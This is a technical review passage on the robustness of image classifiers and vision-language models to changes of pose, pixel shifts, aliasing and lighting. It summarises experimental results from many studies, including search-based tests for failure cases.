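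Even in their hardest test, though, Abbas and Deny kept objects near the centre of the picture, whereas some of the 2018 objects were partly outside it. If rotation, small size and cropping each reduced a classifier's accuracy to 40 per cent, then by the formula above all three together would reduce it to 6.4 per cent. The 40 per cent is invented, but the example shows that accuracy can fall to a few per cent even when no single change would lower it that far.

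The choice of objects also differs. ObjectPose has fewer objects with easily confused labels than the 2018 study, which included a minivan and a minibus, and it accepts either "table lamp" or "lampshade" for its lamp. Accuracy on each of its objects had to be above 90 per cent in the usual views, which is higher than the average for the 2018 objects.

Finally, Inception-v3 predates most of the 38 networks. How much this contributes is unclear, because no network took both tests under the same conditions.

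### Whether rendered pictures mislead

The artificial look of rendered pictures could still be causing some of these errors. To test this, Leclerc and colleagues obtained a 3D model of a real room and rendered scenes in it. For each object, they picked five scenes that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly and five that it had mislabelled. They then used a phone app to help them arrange the real objects in the room to match each scene, and took photographs.

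The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85 per cent of cases. By design, it failed on half the renderings, so the two results would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time if they were unrelated. Agreement was higher for a bowl, a mug and a sandal than for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, possibly because shiny surfaces are hard to render.

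Networks can also be trained on rendered pictures before they are tested on them. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) created more than 7 million renderings of objects from 54 categories and gave 11 networks extra training on renderings of the objects in a single standard pose. The networks then labelled 82.7 per cent of held-out objects correctly in that pose, so the artificial look was no longer much of an obstacle. Their accuracy fell by an average of 50.0 percentage points when the pose changed, compared with 22.1 for the background, 20.2 for the object's size, 6.4 for its position in the picture and 3.2 for the colour of the light.

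The drop in accuracy depends on how far each factor varies, and pose and size have no common unit, so these numbers do not show that pose is inherently more than twice as harmful as size. The extra training may also have taught the networks to rely on the standard pose. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained only the last layer of each network, the drop for pose was smaller, at 42.0 points.

In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) dealt with the problem by counting differently. Their Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset has 272,000 renderings of 92 models of everyday objects, such as frying pans and laptops, in a simulated kitchen with 27 kinds of lighting. They compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with Swin, a vision transformer, in pairs of similar size. For each change they measured

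share kept = (number right both before and after the change) / (number right before the change)

If a network recognises 80 of 100 objects in the starting view, and 60 of those 80 after the camera moves, the share kept is 75 per cent. This calculation leaves out objects that the network could not recognise in the starting rendering. The drawback is that the share starts at 100 per cent and can only fall, because objects recognised only in the new view do not count. A new view that is no harder than the first will therefore lower the share if the network fails on different objects.

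The camera started 45 degrees above the horizontal. For both types of network, the share of correct answers that stayed correct fell sharply as the camera moved down to the object's level or up to directly overhead. The largest ConvNeXt did best, keeping about 73 per cent of its correct answers in the overhead view. Ruiz and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five, which is more lenient than ObjectPose's top-1 rule, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

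On average, ConvNeXt kept more of its correct answers than Swin when objects turned or shrank, and Swin kept more when something hid most of the object. There were exceptions. For example, the smallest Swin did slightly better than its ConvNeXt counterpart on very small objects. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues found a clear difference in robustness between convolutional networks and transformers, so any advantage probably depends on the particular networks and is small compared with the effect of the view.

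Accuracy drops much less on photographs. Abbas and Deny compared accuracy on about 10,000 pictures from CO3D, a collection of videos that workers filmed while walking around everyday objects, with accuracy on pictures of the same ten categories from ImageNetV2, a newer test set of mostly ordinary views. Average accuracy across the networks was 5.2 points lower on CO3D, and four networks did almost equally well on both. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 10.4 points lower than on ImageNet, which shows that changing the source of the photographs can lower accuracy more than walking around the object.

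The small drop doesn't contradict ObjectPose, because the two sets contain different poses. A person walking around a bench or parking meter sees it from every side, but always upright. The videos therefore vary mainly in yaw and include few of the pitched and rolled views on which the networks did worst. Other differences between the two collections, such as their backgrounds and cameras, may also account for part of the 5.2-point drop.

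In OOD-CV, unseen poses lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 11.4 points in the first version and 7.8 in the second. Zhao and colleagues split existing photographs so that the poses in the test set did not occur in the training set, and added others from the internet. "Unseen" therefore means missing from that training set, so a car seen from behind could count. ResNet-50 had also been trained on ImageNet beforehand, so it may have seen many of these poses already. The test pictures were cropped to the object, which removes most of the variation in size, and there were only ten labels to choose from.

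This also explains why pose ranks so differently across the studies. It was the most harmful of the five factors in the renderings by Ibrahim and colleagues, but the least harmful of the six in the second version by Zhao and colleagues, where occlusion caused a drop of 25.4 points. Photographs seldom show buses or sofas on their sides, so they mostly test milder changes of pose.

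## Small changes of view that change the answer

Classifiers change their answers even when the view stays ordinary and the picture moves by only a pixel or turns by a few degrees. A lack of similar training pictures could explain why a network mislabels a tank on its side, but it is a less obvious explanation for these errors. The 2018 sensitivity test, with its median changes of 8 to 10 degrees, suggested that small changes matter, although many of its starting poses were probably strange already. Other experiments started from ordinary photographs, or from views that the training set was designed to cover.

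### One-pixel changes

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) measured how often a one-pixel change alters the top-1 label. They tested six pretrained convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each in two versions that people can't tell apart. They made the versions in four ways. In the crop test, they cut a random square out of the photograph, then cut a second square shifted diagonally by one pixel. In the embedding test, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background 224 pixels square, and moved it by one pixel. The third test was the same, except that they filled the background with colours blended from the photograph. In the fourth, they kept the photograph in place on a black background and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

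In some of these tests, an arbitrary one-pixel change altered the label in nearly 30 per cent of cases. The highest rates come from shrunken photographs with a border, which differ slightly from ordinary pictures. For VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121, the label changed in 11 to 29 per cent of cases on a black background and 5 to 14 per cent in the crop test. These rates include changes from one wrong label to another.

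### Aliasing

Moving an object within a picture can change the scores of most convolutional networks because they subsample. To save computation, some layers keep only every second value in each direction. Convolution itself is equivariant to shifts, so without subsampling, moving a bus should only move the filters' responses to it. ResNet-50 averages each filter's responses over the whole picture before computing its scores, so the scores should then stay the same.

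Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with a single row of numbers:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max-pooling, a common way to shrink a map, replaces each number with the larger of itself and its right-hand neighbour, and then keeps every second result. If the row wraps around at the end, the first step gives

0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1

and keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers leaves 0, 1, 0, 1. Now shift the original row one step to the left. The same procedure leaves 1, 1, 1, 1. The pattern has not changed, but the total has doubled from 2 to 4, and the next layer receives a different input.

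Engineers call this aliasing. Samples taken too far apart can't represent fine detail, which then shows up as something else, as when a wheel in a film seems to spin backwards. According to the sampling theorem, the samples must be frequent enough to take at least two per cycle of the finest detail in the signal. The usual remedy is to blur the signal first, which removes detail that is too fine. In the example, let each number become a weighted average of itself (one half) and its two neighbours (one quarter each). The row before subsampling is then

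0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75

Keeping every second number leaves 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The two rows are now much closer than before, and each adds up to 3.

A network that subsamples by two without blurring is guaranteed to give the same result only when the image shifts by an even number of pixels. Each further subsampling layer doubles that step. Azulay and Weiss put the total factor for one of their networks, InceptionResNetV2, at 60, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 (60²) combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts. When they trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers, one-pixel shifts changed the label less than 5 per cent of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones.

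### Anti-aliased networks

Zhang added a blur before subsampling in several standard networks and retrained them. For ResNet-50, the share of photographs that kept the same label under two different shifts rose by up to 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy on ImageNet also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

In Azulay and Weiss's own tests of these anti-aliased networks, a one-pixel shift still changed the label of small embedded photographs about 15 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the non-linear operations that networks apply after the blur, which can create new fine detail. Suppose blurring and subsampling turn a signal into 0, 4, 4, 0, and the same signal shifted by one step into 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8. If the next operation sets every number below 5 to zero, the first becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 and the second 0, 6, 0, 0. The totals are now 0 and 6, so the network can again respond differently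 to the two positions.

*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) deals with this by changing the non-linear operations as well as the subsampling. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), the network instead selects which values to keep based on the values themselves. In the max-pooling example, it could keep whichever half of the numbers has the larger total. That half is 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift, so the output stays the same without any blurring.

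Both designs are completely or almost completely invariant to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge of the picture come back at the opposite edge. But when a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture and something new enters on the other side.

### Typical and atypical photographs

Aliasing explains why the architecture doesn't guarantee invariance, but a network could still learn it. Training normally uses random crops, so the network is as likely to receive a photograph as a copy shifted by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches invariance only for pictures similar to those in the training set. They measured how typical each test photograph was by comparing its ResNet-50 features with those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. In the crop test, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but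 it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30 per cent of the time.

Low confidence may explain part of this. Networks tend to be less confident about atypical photographs, and when the two highest scores are almost equal, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order. However, the average change in the probability of the top label was also larger for atypical photographs, so near-ties can't be the whole explanation.

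An experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels square, supports the argument about training. Training on shrunken and shifted copies made a network's answers more consistent mainly on pictures shrunken and shifted in the same way. A network that never subsampled was completely invariant, even for sizes that were not in its training data, and was about as accurate as the ordinary version. Removing subsampling is practical for such small pictures, but for larger ones it takes too much computation.

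### Small rotations and larger shifts

In its ImageNet experiments, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* rotated pictures in-plane by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10 per cent of their width. The researchers applied either one random transformation or the worst of 775 (31 angles combined with 25 shifts). The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with standard training, which scored 76.0 per cent on unaltered photographs.

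| Transformation | One chosen at random | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotation only | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Both | 63.4% | 31.4% |

A single random transformation therefore lowers accuracy by about 13 percentage points, while a search lowers it by about 45. Most photographs were misclassified at only a few points on the grid, but a substantial minority were misclassified at a fifth of them or more. A classifier could be wrong at one angle, right at a slightly larger one and wrong again beyond that.

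Turning or shifting a photograph pushes some of it out of the frame. To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers added black borders wide enough to keep everything in view and trained networks on the bordered pictures. Accuracy fell even further, from 73.6 per cent to 46.6 for random transformations and 15.4 for the worst ones.

Data augmentation with random rotations and shifts raised accuracy on the worst transformations found by a search only from 31.4 to 32.9 per cent, and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 10 points. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each picture worked better, raising accuracy on the worst transformations to 52.8 per cent with no loss on unaltered photographs. Adding a majority vote over several transformed copies of each test picture raised it further, to 56 per cent.

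### Larger models

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the one-pixel test on models with far more training data. These included OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on 2 billion pictures with text, and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabeled pictures. They imitated a small turn of the camera by moving a 224-by-224-pixel crop within a slightly larger photograph. Every crop of the 1,000 photographs showed the whole object.

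The study is best known for its finding that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the output for about 40 per cent of pictures. This output is not the label. Shifman and Weiss used each model's internal features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether any one-pixel shift led to a different match. Two of those 1,300 pictures can be almost equally similar, so the match can change when the features have barely moved. Labels changed much less often:

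| Model | Label changed by a random one-pixel shift | Label changed by the worst one-pixel shift | Closest match changed by the worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

DINOv2 is steadier than ResNet-50, but OpenCLIP is not, at least in its labels, which came from a different method. The alias-free network, trained on much less data, is the steadiest of the four. A large ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet also did slightly better than DINOv2. A very large training set is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of stability.

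Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every smaller crop of the picture, and the network receives only the crop with the highest score. A slightly shifted picture contains nearly all the same crops, so the formula usually selects the same one. For DINOv2, this reduced worst-case label changes from 6.6 to about 1.3 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

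Vision transformers such as DINOv2 have a version of the subsampling problem because they cut the picture into patches along a fixed grid. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the grid's position by its horizontal and vertical offsets. Patches 16 pixels wide allow 256 positions, and the model's output can differ between them. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a small transformer gave the same label after 83.7 per cent of random cyclic shifts. An alias-free version did so after 99.2 per cent, with almost the same accuracy on unshifted pictures.

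Chat models also change their answers after small shifts. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) report that the open model Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, but "no" after the picture was shifted by two pixels. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 560 pictures, using cyclic sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels. GPT-4o changed its answer on 8 per cent of the shifted pictures, and at least one shift changed its answer for 19 per cent of the originals. The figures for Gemini were 7 and 17 per cent. Rotations of 30 degrees to either side had similar effects, although the right answers to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, depend on orientation.

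In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), small shifts changed 6.2 per cent of the answers from Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model from a later generation. Many of the changes were corrections. In one run of about 28,000 trials, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right, so accuracy fell by only about 0.3 points. Measuring only average accuracy would therefore miss most of this instability. Larger models in the same families were more accurate but generally no steadier. Part of that comparison used pictures with misleading text written across them, which changed answers more often than shifts did.

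*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports how more recent frontier models respond to a slight change in a picture's exposure rather than its position. On science questions that take several steps of reasoning, the answer changed in 9.6 per cent of cases for GPT-5.5 and 21.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, although both models got more than 90 per cent of the original questions right. Some of these changes may have arisen in the reasoning rather than in recognising objects. Chat models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, and the researchers could switch this variation off only where the model allowed it.

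### Errors within the range of the training data

A failure on an ordinary-looking photograph could be due to a gap in the training data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, addressed this by rendering the whole training set themselves. They took 440 3D models from 11 categories and rendered each one 1,000 times. Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it looks at, three for its tilt and one for its field of view. Each picture has one to four lights, and 11 numbers describe each light. The researchers sampled camera positions evenly from all directions around the object and the other settings uniformly from fixed ranges. All objects had the same plain material and background.

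A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures correctly labelled 75 per cent of new renderings of the same 3D models and 70 per cent of renderings of held-out objects. Its errors showed no clear pattern in camera position or tilt, which suggests that upside-down views are not especially hard for a network when they are as common in training as upright ones.

To look for errors close to correctly labelled pictures, the team developed CMA-Search. It starts from the camera settings of a correctly labelled picture and works as follows:

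1. Draw a group of new settings at random from a bell-shaped distribution around the current ones, staying within the training range.
2. Render a picture for each. If the network mislabels one, stop.
3. Otherwise, keep the settings that gave the correct label the lowest probability, and move and reshape the distribution to favour similar ones.
4. Repeat for up to 15 rounds.

When CMA-Search varied the camera's position, it found an error for 71 per cent of the correctly labelled pictures, with a mean change of 1.83 per cent in the position. When it varied the lights instead, it found an error for 42 per cent, with a mean change of 6.52 per cent. Each rate is an average over ten batches of only 20 pictures.

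Vision transformers did worse, and a small camera movement could cause an error on about 85 per cent of pictures. An anti-aliased network reduced the rate to 45 per cent, and a network exactly invariant to cyclic shifts reduced it to 53 per cent. Aliasing may therefore contribute to these errors, but it can't explain all of them.

The size of the camera movement is hard to judge from a percentage. The camera was between 0.5 and 8 units from the centre of the scene, so each coordinate could range from −8 to 8. If the 1.83 per cent refers to that 16-unit range, the camera moved by about 0.3 units. That movement is a turn of about 4 degrees around an object 4 units away, but about 17 degrees around an object 1 unit away.

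The training pictures covered the whole range of camera and light settings, but only sparsely. A regular grid of about 1,000 pictures would allow only two values for each of the ten camera numbers, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the lights add at least 11 more numbers. Although the training set had no systematic gaps, a picture could still be quite different from the nearest training picture of the same object. The experiment therefore rules out a bias towards certain views as the cause of the errors, but not a shortage of data.

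### Two explanations for nearby errors

Madan and colleagues compare two explanations. One is that the network's decision boundary, the border between inputs it labels differently, is poorly regularised. Regularisation discourages a network from learning a needlessly complicated function. Without enough of it, small pockets of error could be scattered among correctly labelled inputs, and stronger regularisation should remove them.

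The other theory, the ground-truth boundary theory, is that the network's boundary is smooth but slightly misplaced. Even a slight misplacement matters in high dimensions, because most of the data lie close to the true boundary of their class. If points are spread evenly through a square with sides of length 1, only 4 per cent are within 0.01 of an edge. In a 100-dimensional cube with the same side length, 87 per cent are within 0.01 of a face (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If a network misplaces the faces a little, nearly every point is close to one that the network misclassifies, although it misclassifies few random points. Regularisation would not help much, because the training set contains too few points near the boundary to show where it lies.

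To tell the two apart, the researchers used synthetic data in which the true boundary is known. One class filled a cube with coordinates from −10 to 10, and the other filled a cube with coordinates from 20 to 40. Networks classified the points with more than 99 per cent accuracy, yet CMA-Search found errors near almost every correctly labelled point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training points needed almost a hundredfold, and 10 million points were not enough for 500 dimensions.

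The team then plotted two-dimensional slices through the data. In every slice the errors formed a single continuous region next to the edge of the class, as the ground-truth boundary theory predicts. Another result fits the theory less well. One network had become robust in 20 dimensions, but when the team retrained it on the same data from different initial weights, the share of points with a nearby error rose to 99 per cent. The true boundary was the same each time, so its position alone can't determine whether a network is robust.

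The researchers could not make such plots for pictures of objects, because nobody can say exactly where the boundary between two categories of object lies. CMA-Search found errors near many correctly labelled renderings, which both explanations predict. The theory is also hard to apply to changes of view. Moving the camera never turns a bus into a chair, so a search over camera settings crosses no true boundary. For the theory to apply, pictures of different categories would have to lie close together in some other sense, for instance because a bus and another object look alike from certain angles.

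The evidence from photographs is thinner still. Madan and colleagues used a program that generates slightly different views of a photograph, and found similar errors by ResNet-18 and CLIP on ImageNet pictures. They give examples but no failure rate. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ResNet-50 failed at scattered angles, which looks more like pockets of error than a single misplaced boundary. But aliasing could produce the same pattern, because its effect rises and falls as the picture moves across the sampling grid.

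## Changes of lighting

Most of the experiments so far moved the object or the camera and left the lights alone, but changes in lighting can also cause errors. Madan and colleagues searched over lighting and, for 42 per cent of the correctly labelled pictures, found similar lighting that produced an error. The search looked for worst cases, however, and "lighting" covers several physical changes that affect a picture in different ways.

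### From light to pixel values

The simplest rule for shading a 3D model is named after Johann Heinrich Lambert, an eighteenth-century mathematician, and applies to matt surfaces such as plaster:

pixel = surface colour × (ambient + directional × max(0, n·l))

Ambient is the strength of the light that reaches every surface equally, as light from an overcast sky roughly does. Directional is the strength of the light from a single direction, such as the sun's. The symbols n and l are arrows of length 1, where n points straight out of the surface and l points towards the light. Their product n·l is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for a surface that faces the light, 0.5 for one turned 60 degrees away and 0 for one that is edge-on. It is negative for surfaces facing away from the light, and the rule replaces negative values with zero. A renderer applies the rule to red, green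 and blue separately.

Suppose a bus has a surface colour of 0.5, the ambient light is 0.4, and the sun is straight overhead with a strength of 0.8. The roof then has a brightness of 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.6, and the sides have a brightness of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the sun sinks until it shines straight at one side, that side rises to 0.6 and the roof falls to 0.2. The roof goes from three times as bright as that side to a third as bright, even though the paint hasn't changed.

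The rule leaves out shadows that one object casts on another and reflections from shiny surfaces. It also sets no upper limit on a pixel's value, whereas cameras and screens cap values at a maximum, usually written as 1.

### What normalisation can undo

Normalisation rescales the numbers in a picture before the classifier uses them. One version subtracts the picture's mean value and divides by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values are spread:

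x′ = (x − mean) / standard deviation

If all the lights become twice as strong, every pixel value doubles, and so do the mean and the standard deviation. The result x′ stays the same, so this step makes a classifier exactly invariant to overall brightness, provided no pixel reaches the maximum value. But most ImageNet classifiers subtract a fixed mean and divide by a fixed standard deviation, both calculated from the training set. That does not cancel a change in brightness, so they have to learn to tolerate it.

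Coloured light multiplies an image's red, green and blue values by different factors. Normalising each colour separately undoes this, but it also removes the colour of the objects themselves. A close-up of a yellow bus in white light can have the same average colour as a close-up of a white bus in yellow light, so both get the same correction.

Multiplying every pixel by the same factor cannot undo a change in the direction of the light. In the example, the roof's value falls to a third while the side's value triples, and correcting this would require knowing which way each surface faces. A cast shadow has a similar effect, and its edge adds an outline that may look like part of an object. Glare adds light that does not carry the surface's colour, and it erases detail where it pushes pixels to their maximum value.

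Dim light also obscures detail with noise, because light arrives as separate photons. If one point of a camera's sensor catches 10,000 photons on average, the count varies by about 100, or 1 per cent, but at an average of 100 photons it varies by about 10, or 10 per cent. Brightening the picture afterwards amplifies the noise too.

### The three light settings of 2018

Alcorn and colleagues repeated their random sampling of poses under three lighting settings, called bright, medium and dark. The light was white, and its directional part came from straight above. The last three columns of the table were calculated by applying the Lambert rule to an upright bus, assuming that the renderer used the rule in the form given above.

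| Setting | Directional | Ambient | Factor for the roof | Factor for the sides | Roof ÷ sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.75 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Dark | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The dark setting is the medium setting at half strength. Only the bright setting changes the balance between the surfaces, and the change is much smaller than the reversal in the low-sun example. The test therefore mostly varied brightness. It did not include coloured light or light from the side, from behind the object or from the camera.

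Normalisation would still not have undone all the differences. The bright setting pushes any roof colour above 0.36 past the maximum of 1, so a pale roof probably lost its markings. The plain grey background, averaging about 0.45, stayed the same in all the pictures. A side panel with a surface colour of 0.9 stands out clearly against it in medium light, but in the dark setting the panel's value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, about the same as the background's.

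For each object, Alcorn and colleagues recorded the largest difference in accuracy between any two of the three lighting settings. The median difference was 2.29 percentage points. They reasonably conclude that accuracy is low in all three settings and that changing the light would not alter their finding about poses.

But the result can't show that lighting hardly matters. The median accuracy was 3.09 per cent, and 2.29 points is about three quarters of that. An object with accuracies of 1.9, 3.2 and 4.2 per cent would be typical on both measures, and the classifier would recognise it more than twice as often in the best light as in the worst. An accuracy of about 3 per cent also can't fall by more than about 3 points, however harmful the light is. Upright objects would have made a better test, since Inception-v3 recognised most of them, but the group rendered them under only one light setting.

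The wrong labels also stayed similar across lighting settings. Alcorn and colleagues listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object in each setting, and divided the number of labels on all three lists by the number on at least one. The median was 47.10 per cent. Because the divisor is larger than 50, a ratio this high means that the three lists share between about 29 and 36 of their 50 labels. Much of the variety in the errors therefore comes from the pose and the object, whatever the brightness.

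### Lighting that is new to the classifier

Madan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet*, tested classifiers under new lighting that was not chosen to cause errors. They rebuilt 1,288 scanned rooms as 3D scenes and rendered them with five separate sets of lighting. Each set had its own 50 recordings of outdoor light and its own range of colours for the indoor lamps, so a new set could change the direction, strength and colour of the light at once. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise 13 kinds of indoor object under some of the sets and tested it under the remaining one.

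After training on one set, the network labelled 85 per cent of the objects correctly under the new lighting. With the same number of training pictures drawn from four sets, it labelled 94 per cent correctly. Accuracy was much lower for unseen camera angles, rising only from 63 to 73 per cent, and in between for unseen surface materials, rising from 64 to 89 per cent. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found pose far more harmful than the colour of the light.

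The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. In a comparison of network designs, it gives the same 85, 64 and 63 per cent for a ResNet that it describes as trained on four sets. In both passages, new lighting is the easiest of the three changes. The 85 per cent also doesn't mean that new lighting lowered accuracy by 15 points, since the network may have mislabelled some objects under familiar lighting too.

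The team repeated the experiment with photographs, changing the white balance to imitate new lighting. As the training set became more varied, accuracy rose from 93 to 100 per cent, compared with a rise from 46 to 75 per cent for new viewpoints. Changing the white balance mainly rescales the three colours, so these pictures test only a mild form of new lighting.

Editing the training pictures was also a poor substitute for varying the lighting. Networks trained on one set of lighting conditions, with random rotations and changes of size and contrast, did worse under new lighting than networks trained on four sets. The formula suggests that this is because a contrast edit changes all pixels by the same rule, while moving a lamp brightens some surfaces and darkens others.

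Showing a ResNet the rest of the room as well as the object raised its accuracy under new lighting from 85 to 95 per cent. The room may help the network correct for the lighting. For example, a white wall that looks orange suggests an orange lamp. The room may also indicate which objects are likely to be there. This second explanation probably accounts for part of the gain, because the room also raised accuracy on new materials, from 64 to 83 per cent.

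Ordinary training encourages a network to ignore the light. In *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to take account of it, partly because theories of human vision hold that people estimate the light in a scene and correct for it. They rendered each of about 102,000 views of a simulated environment under ten kinds of lighting, then trained a ResNet-50 to group pictures by what they show and by their lighting at once. It did consistently better than networks with the same architecture and amount of training that learned only to group pictures by what they show, both on ImageNet and on ExDark, a collection of about 12,000 photographs taken in poor light.

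### Darkness

*Accurate Simulation Pipeline for Passive Single-Photon Imaging* (2026) describes a small experiment in which training at varied light levels removed nearly all of the accuracy loss caused by dim light. The researchers trained versions of a simple network on simulated pictures of handwritten digits, as a camera that counts single photons would record them, and tested them on 256 printed digits photographed with a real camera of this kind. At 5 lux, about the level of a dimly lit street, a network trained at one brighter level read 83.9 per cent of the digits correctly, while a network trained at all the light levels read 90.9 per cent. At 30 lux, both read 91.8 per cent. Black digits on white paper are an easy case, though, because they remain legible long after finer detail has disappeared.

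Tests of vision-language models in low light need realistic noise. Darkening a finished photograph adds almost no noise, so simply rescaling its brightness could restore most of the image. *DarkQA* (2025), a set of about 9,400 questions on indoor scenes, instead reduces the light in the raw sensor values, adds sensor noise and then processes the result roughly as a camera would. The paper also checks the simulation against real pairs of bright and dark photographs, and reports that low light exposed weaknesses in a wide range of vision-language models.

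The losses can be large. In *SynDORBench* (2026), many models comfortably reached an F1-score of 0.8 by day, but none did at night. The F1-score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The paper calls the models "effectively non-operational" at night, but missing this threshold does not show that, since a score of 0.79 would also miss it. Night-vision enhancement, which compensates for the weak light, recovered part of the loss for several models. A partial recovery is consistent with the photon counts, because processing can restore brightness but not detail that the sensor never recorded. Larger models were not reliably better. The best results overall came from small versions of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, although some mid-sized models looked promising at night.

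*Focus Where It Counts* (2026) reports a milder effect in a system for people with low vision. The system's score for ranking the objects in a scene by importance was 0.60 on the full test set and 0.53 on 50 dark photographs, while the wording of its captions worsened less. The dark photographs showed different scenes from the rest, so lighting may not be the only reason for the difference.

The closest evidence for frontier models is the exposure test by Jung and colleagues. There seems to be no comparable test of these models under glare or coloured light.

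### Lighting found by a search

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, searched for lighting that makes vision-language models fail. Their method, the Illumination Transformation Attack, changes the light in an existing photograph. It represents the new light as a few point sources, three in the main experiments. Each has a centre c, an intensity I and a radius r, and together they give a point z in the picture the light

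F(z) = Σᵢ Iᵢ exp(−‖z − cᵢ‖² / 2rᵢ²)

The formula is a sum of Gaussian, or bell-shaped, spots of light. Each spot falls to 61 per cent of its peak brightness one radius from its centre and to 14 per cent at two. Unlike the Lambert rule, the formula does not include the direction of any surface, because a photograph comes without a 3D model. A separate program called IC-Light has to infer the shapes. IC-Light is a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and it produces a new version of the photograph that appears to be lit as the formula specifies.

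IC-Light provides no usable derivative, so the search works much like CMA-Search. It relights the photograph under 20 settings in each round and can try 4,000 relit versions over 200 rounds. One penalty discourages large changes to the picture's overall appearance, and another discourages placing the light sources close together.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 300 photographs from MS COCO and four versions of CLIP, each choosing among 80 labels.

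| Model | Original photographs | Random relighting | Relighting found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |

The average drop is 18.5 points with random relighting and about 35 with the search, so random relighting alone causes roughly half of the loss. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searching over rotations and shifts more than tripled the loss. But random relighting in this experiment is far from everyday lighting. Each source had a radius of between 10 and 50 pixels, so the settings probably resemble spotlights in a dim room more than daylight. The 18.5 points are an average over that unusual range, and don't measure how often a change in the weather would cause an error.

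The table also suggests that the errors are concentrated in certain photographs. EVA-CLIP mislabelled 7 per cent of the randomly relit pictures. If every photograph had the same 7 per cent chance of an error each time, 100 attempts would produce at least one error for 99.9 per cent of the photographs. The search could make 4,000 attempts, yet EVA-CLIP still labelled 84 per cent of the resulting pictures correctly. This calculation is rough, because the search also had to limit the change in appearance, and it returned a setting drawn from its final distribution, which may not have been the most harmful one it tried. Still, many photographs seem to be safe under most of these lights, unlike the rendered vehicles of 2018 under changes of pose.

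### Whether relighting changes more than the light

An image generator can alter an object while relighting it, in which case the classifier's new label might be reasonable. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2025), who introduced IC-Light in *Scaling In-the-Wild Training for Diffusion-Based Illumination Harmonization and Editing*, name preserving fine detail and surface colour as the main difficulty in building such models. Wang, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found in *WildRelight* that relighting models trained only on synthetic data did poorly on real scenes with carefully measured light. Zhang and colleagues aimed to train IC-Light on more varied pictures, so that result may not apply to it.

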